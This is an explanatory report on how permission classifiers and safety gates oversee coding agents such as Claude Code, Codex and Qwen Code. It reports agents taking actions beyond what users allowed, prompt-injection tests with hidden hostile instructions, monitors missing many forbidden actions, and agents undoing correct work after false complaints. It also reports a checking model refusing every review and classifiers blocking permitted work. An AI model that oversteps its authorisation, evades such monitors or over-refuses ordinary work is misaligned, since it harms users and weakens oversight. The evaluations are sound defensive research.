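The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but it may not carry over to normal use. The testers were working on somebody else's code and had nothing of their own at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like a sensible next step. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

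In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison has other weaknesses. A language model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work because users chose their own mode.

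Anthropic paid two outside organisations for further tests. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, and it caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Anthropic had not seen. These rates don't apply to ordinary work because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

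Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded with the checks switched off. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without the checks, so the test provides almost no evidence of what the classifier adds.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, asked for more independent confirmation of the August results. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

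#### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview on March 24 and general availability on July 10. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14 (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). By December it was the default on every plan for users of a current version in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Automated runs still start in manual mode unless somebody chooses otherwise, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

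### Independent tests with vague instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the request left open how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far (95 percent confidence interval: 74 to 87 percent), some of which never reached the classifier because an earlier tier had allowed them. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70 percent of those that went too far and wrongly flagged 32 percent of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent to their deliberately ambiguous tasks, and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

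In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and to two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each product judged the actions of its own agent:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
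| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the three, so these tasks provide no good evidence that the classifiers could distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. The samples are small, and the interval for Claude Code's miss rate runs from about 35 to 72 percent.

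The verdicts were also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 forbidden actions to Claude Code's classifier three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

#### Rules that nobody had stated

Unstated rules explain most of these misses. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. It's debatable whether approving such actions was an error of judgement, though a cautious classifier could have blocked them until the user clarified the request. An attentive user would have known the rule. The August study didn't test this advantage because its commands were dangerous under any interpretation.

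Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, for example only files in a certain area that belonged to a certain person and part of the project. They resubmitted the same actions:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. The sentence helped the agents even more. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

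The user has to write one extra sentence per task, and it must state the right limits. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete. They did not test the partial or mistaken limits that a busy user might write.

Stating the limits didn't remove every error. Codex rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated authorisation as low for 30 forbidden actions of medium risk but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects would be small or reversible. An overseer who wants an absolute limit would have to prevent a low risk rating from overriding it.

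Using a more capable checking model did not make up for a lack of clear limits. It did not improve results in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, it cut misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests for a second-stage review, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. The same change raised false alarms from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

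### Commands whose danger depends on the situation

Even with clear limits, the classifier may need to know what a command would affect. Yang and colleagues tested this with a standard checking procedure and several language models. When the request stated the limits, the classifier missed 60 percent of the forbidden job cancellations if it couldn't see the results of earlier commands, and 4 percent if it could. Without stated limits, seeing the results didn't reduce misses overall, because knowing who owns a job doesn't help if nobody has said whose jobs the agent may cancel.

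*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) presents 24 scenarios in which a change in circumstances makes a normally safe action harmful. In one, a program is writing heavily to a company's file server. At first it looks like the nightly compression job, and the cautious response is to make a note and wait. Then a monitor shows that the program is encrypting thousands of files, as ransomware does, which makes waiting dangerous.

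A fixed text filter, a safety classifier and a language model with a written policy looked only at the proposed action, and none of them caught any of the 24 harmful choices. The filter and the language model did catch all six openly destructive commands that Choi and Kwon included for comparison. A language model that also received a description of the current situation caught all 24 harmful choices and blocked none of the correct responses.

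Choi and Kwon treat this perfect score as an upper limit because the description contained exactly the facts that made the action harmful, whereas a real safeguard would have to find out which facts mattered. Blocking alone is also not enough in the ransomware case, since preventing the agent from waiting doesn't save the files unless something then stops the program.

Claude Code now collects some of these facts automatically. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, it checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. The command is harmless if there are none, but otherwise it may destroy a day's work. Anthropic had to anticipate this case and write the check for it, much as a user has to anticipate which commands to put in a deny rule.

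### Exact checks and gates on irreversible actions

Some checks need no judgement about permission or circumstances. In *Look Before You Leap: Pre-Action Verification for LLM Agents* (2026), Althoubi tested a program that checks whether a command is valid before it runs. It confirms that the command follows the grammar of the command line and that the named tool exists. On 9,930 commands, these two checks caught exactly half of the invalid ones, with no false alarms. The share was exactly half because the test included four equally common types of error, and the checks detect two of them.

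A third check compares the command's options with those in the tool's help pages. It raised the share of invalid commands caught to 95.8 percent, but it also rejected 10 percent of valid commands, because help pages are often incomplete. Althoubi reduced this to 7 percent, without missing any more errors, by having the program give no verdict on the most ambiguous type of option. The check takes about three milliseconds, but it only detects mistakes, so it would pass a dangerous command, such as one to delete a production database, if it were written correctly.

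A classifier can misjudge ordinary actions if it was trained on a different kind of text. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions partly with a classifier trained to recognise hostile instructions. When the classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these blocks because it misclassified routine file changes, emails and web requests as attacks, with a confidence of 1.00. The designers then sent those types of action to a different check that uses context, and the system blocked none of the 50. With so few examples, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

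Another approach blocks every irreversible action until there is a good reason for it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) studied agents that had completed a task correctly and then received a false complaint. The agents couldn't verify the complaint, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. With no safeguard, two models running in four coding tools damaged the correct work in 41.9 percent of runs.

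Mao and colleagues added a gate that held back deletions and reversals until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time. This cut the share of damaged runs to 11.9 percent. A version of the gate that acted only when the agent seemed to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence cut it to 10.8 percent. A written instruction to find evidence before undoing finished work did nearly as well, at 13.2 percent, without blocking anything.

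The gates therefore left more than a quarter of the original damage in place. The test also used only false complaints, so the results don't show how often a gate would delay an agent with a real fault to repair.
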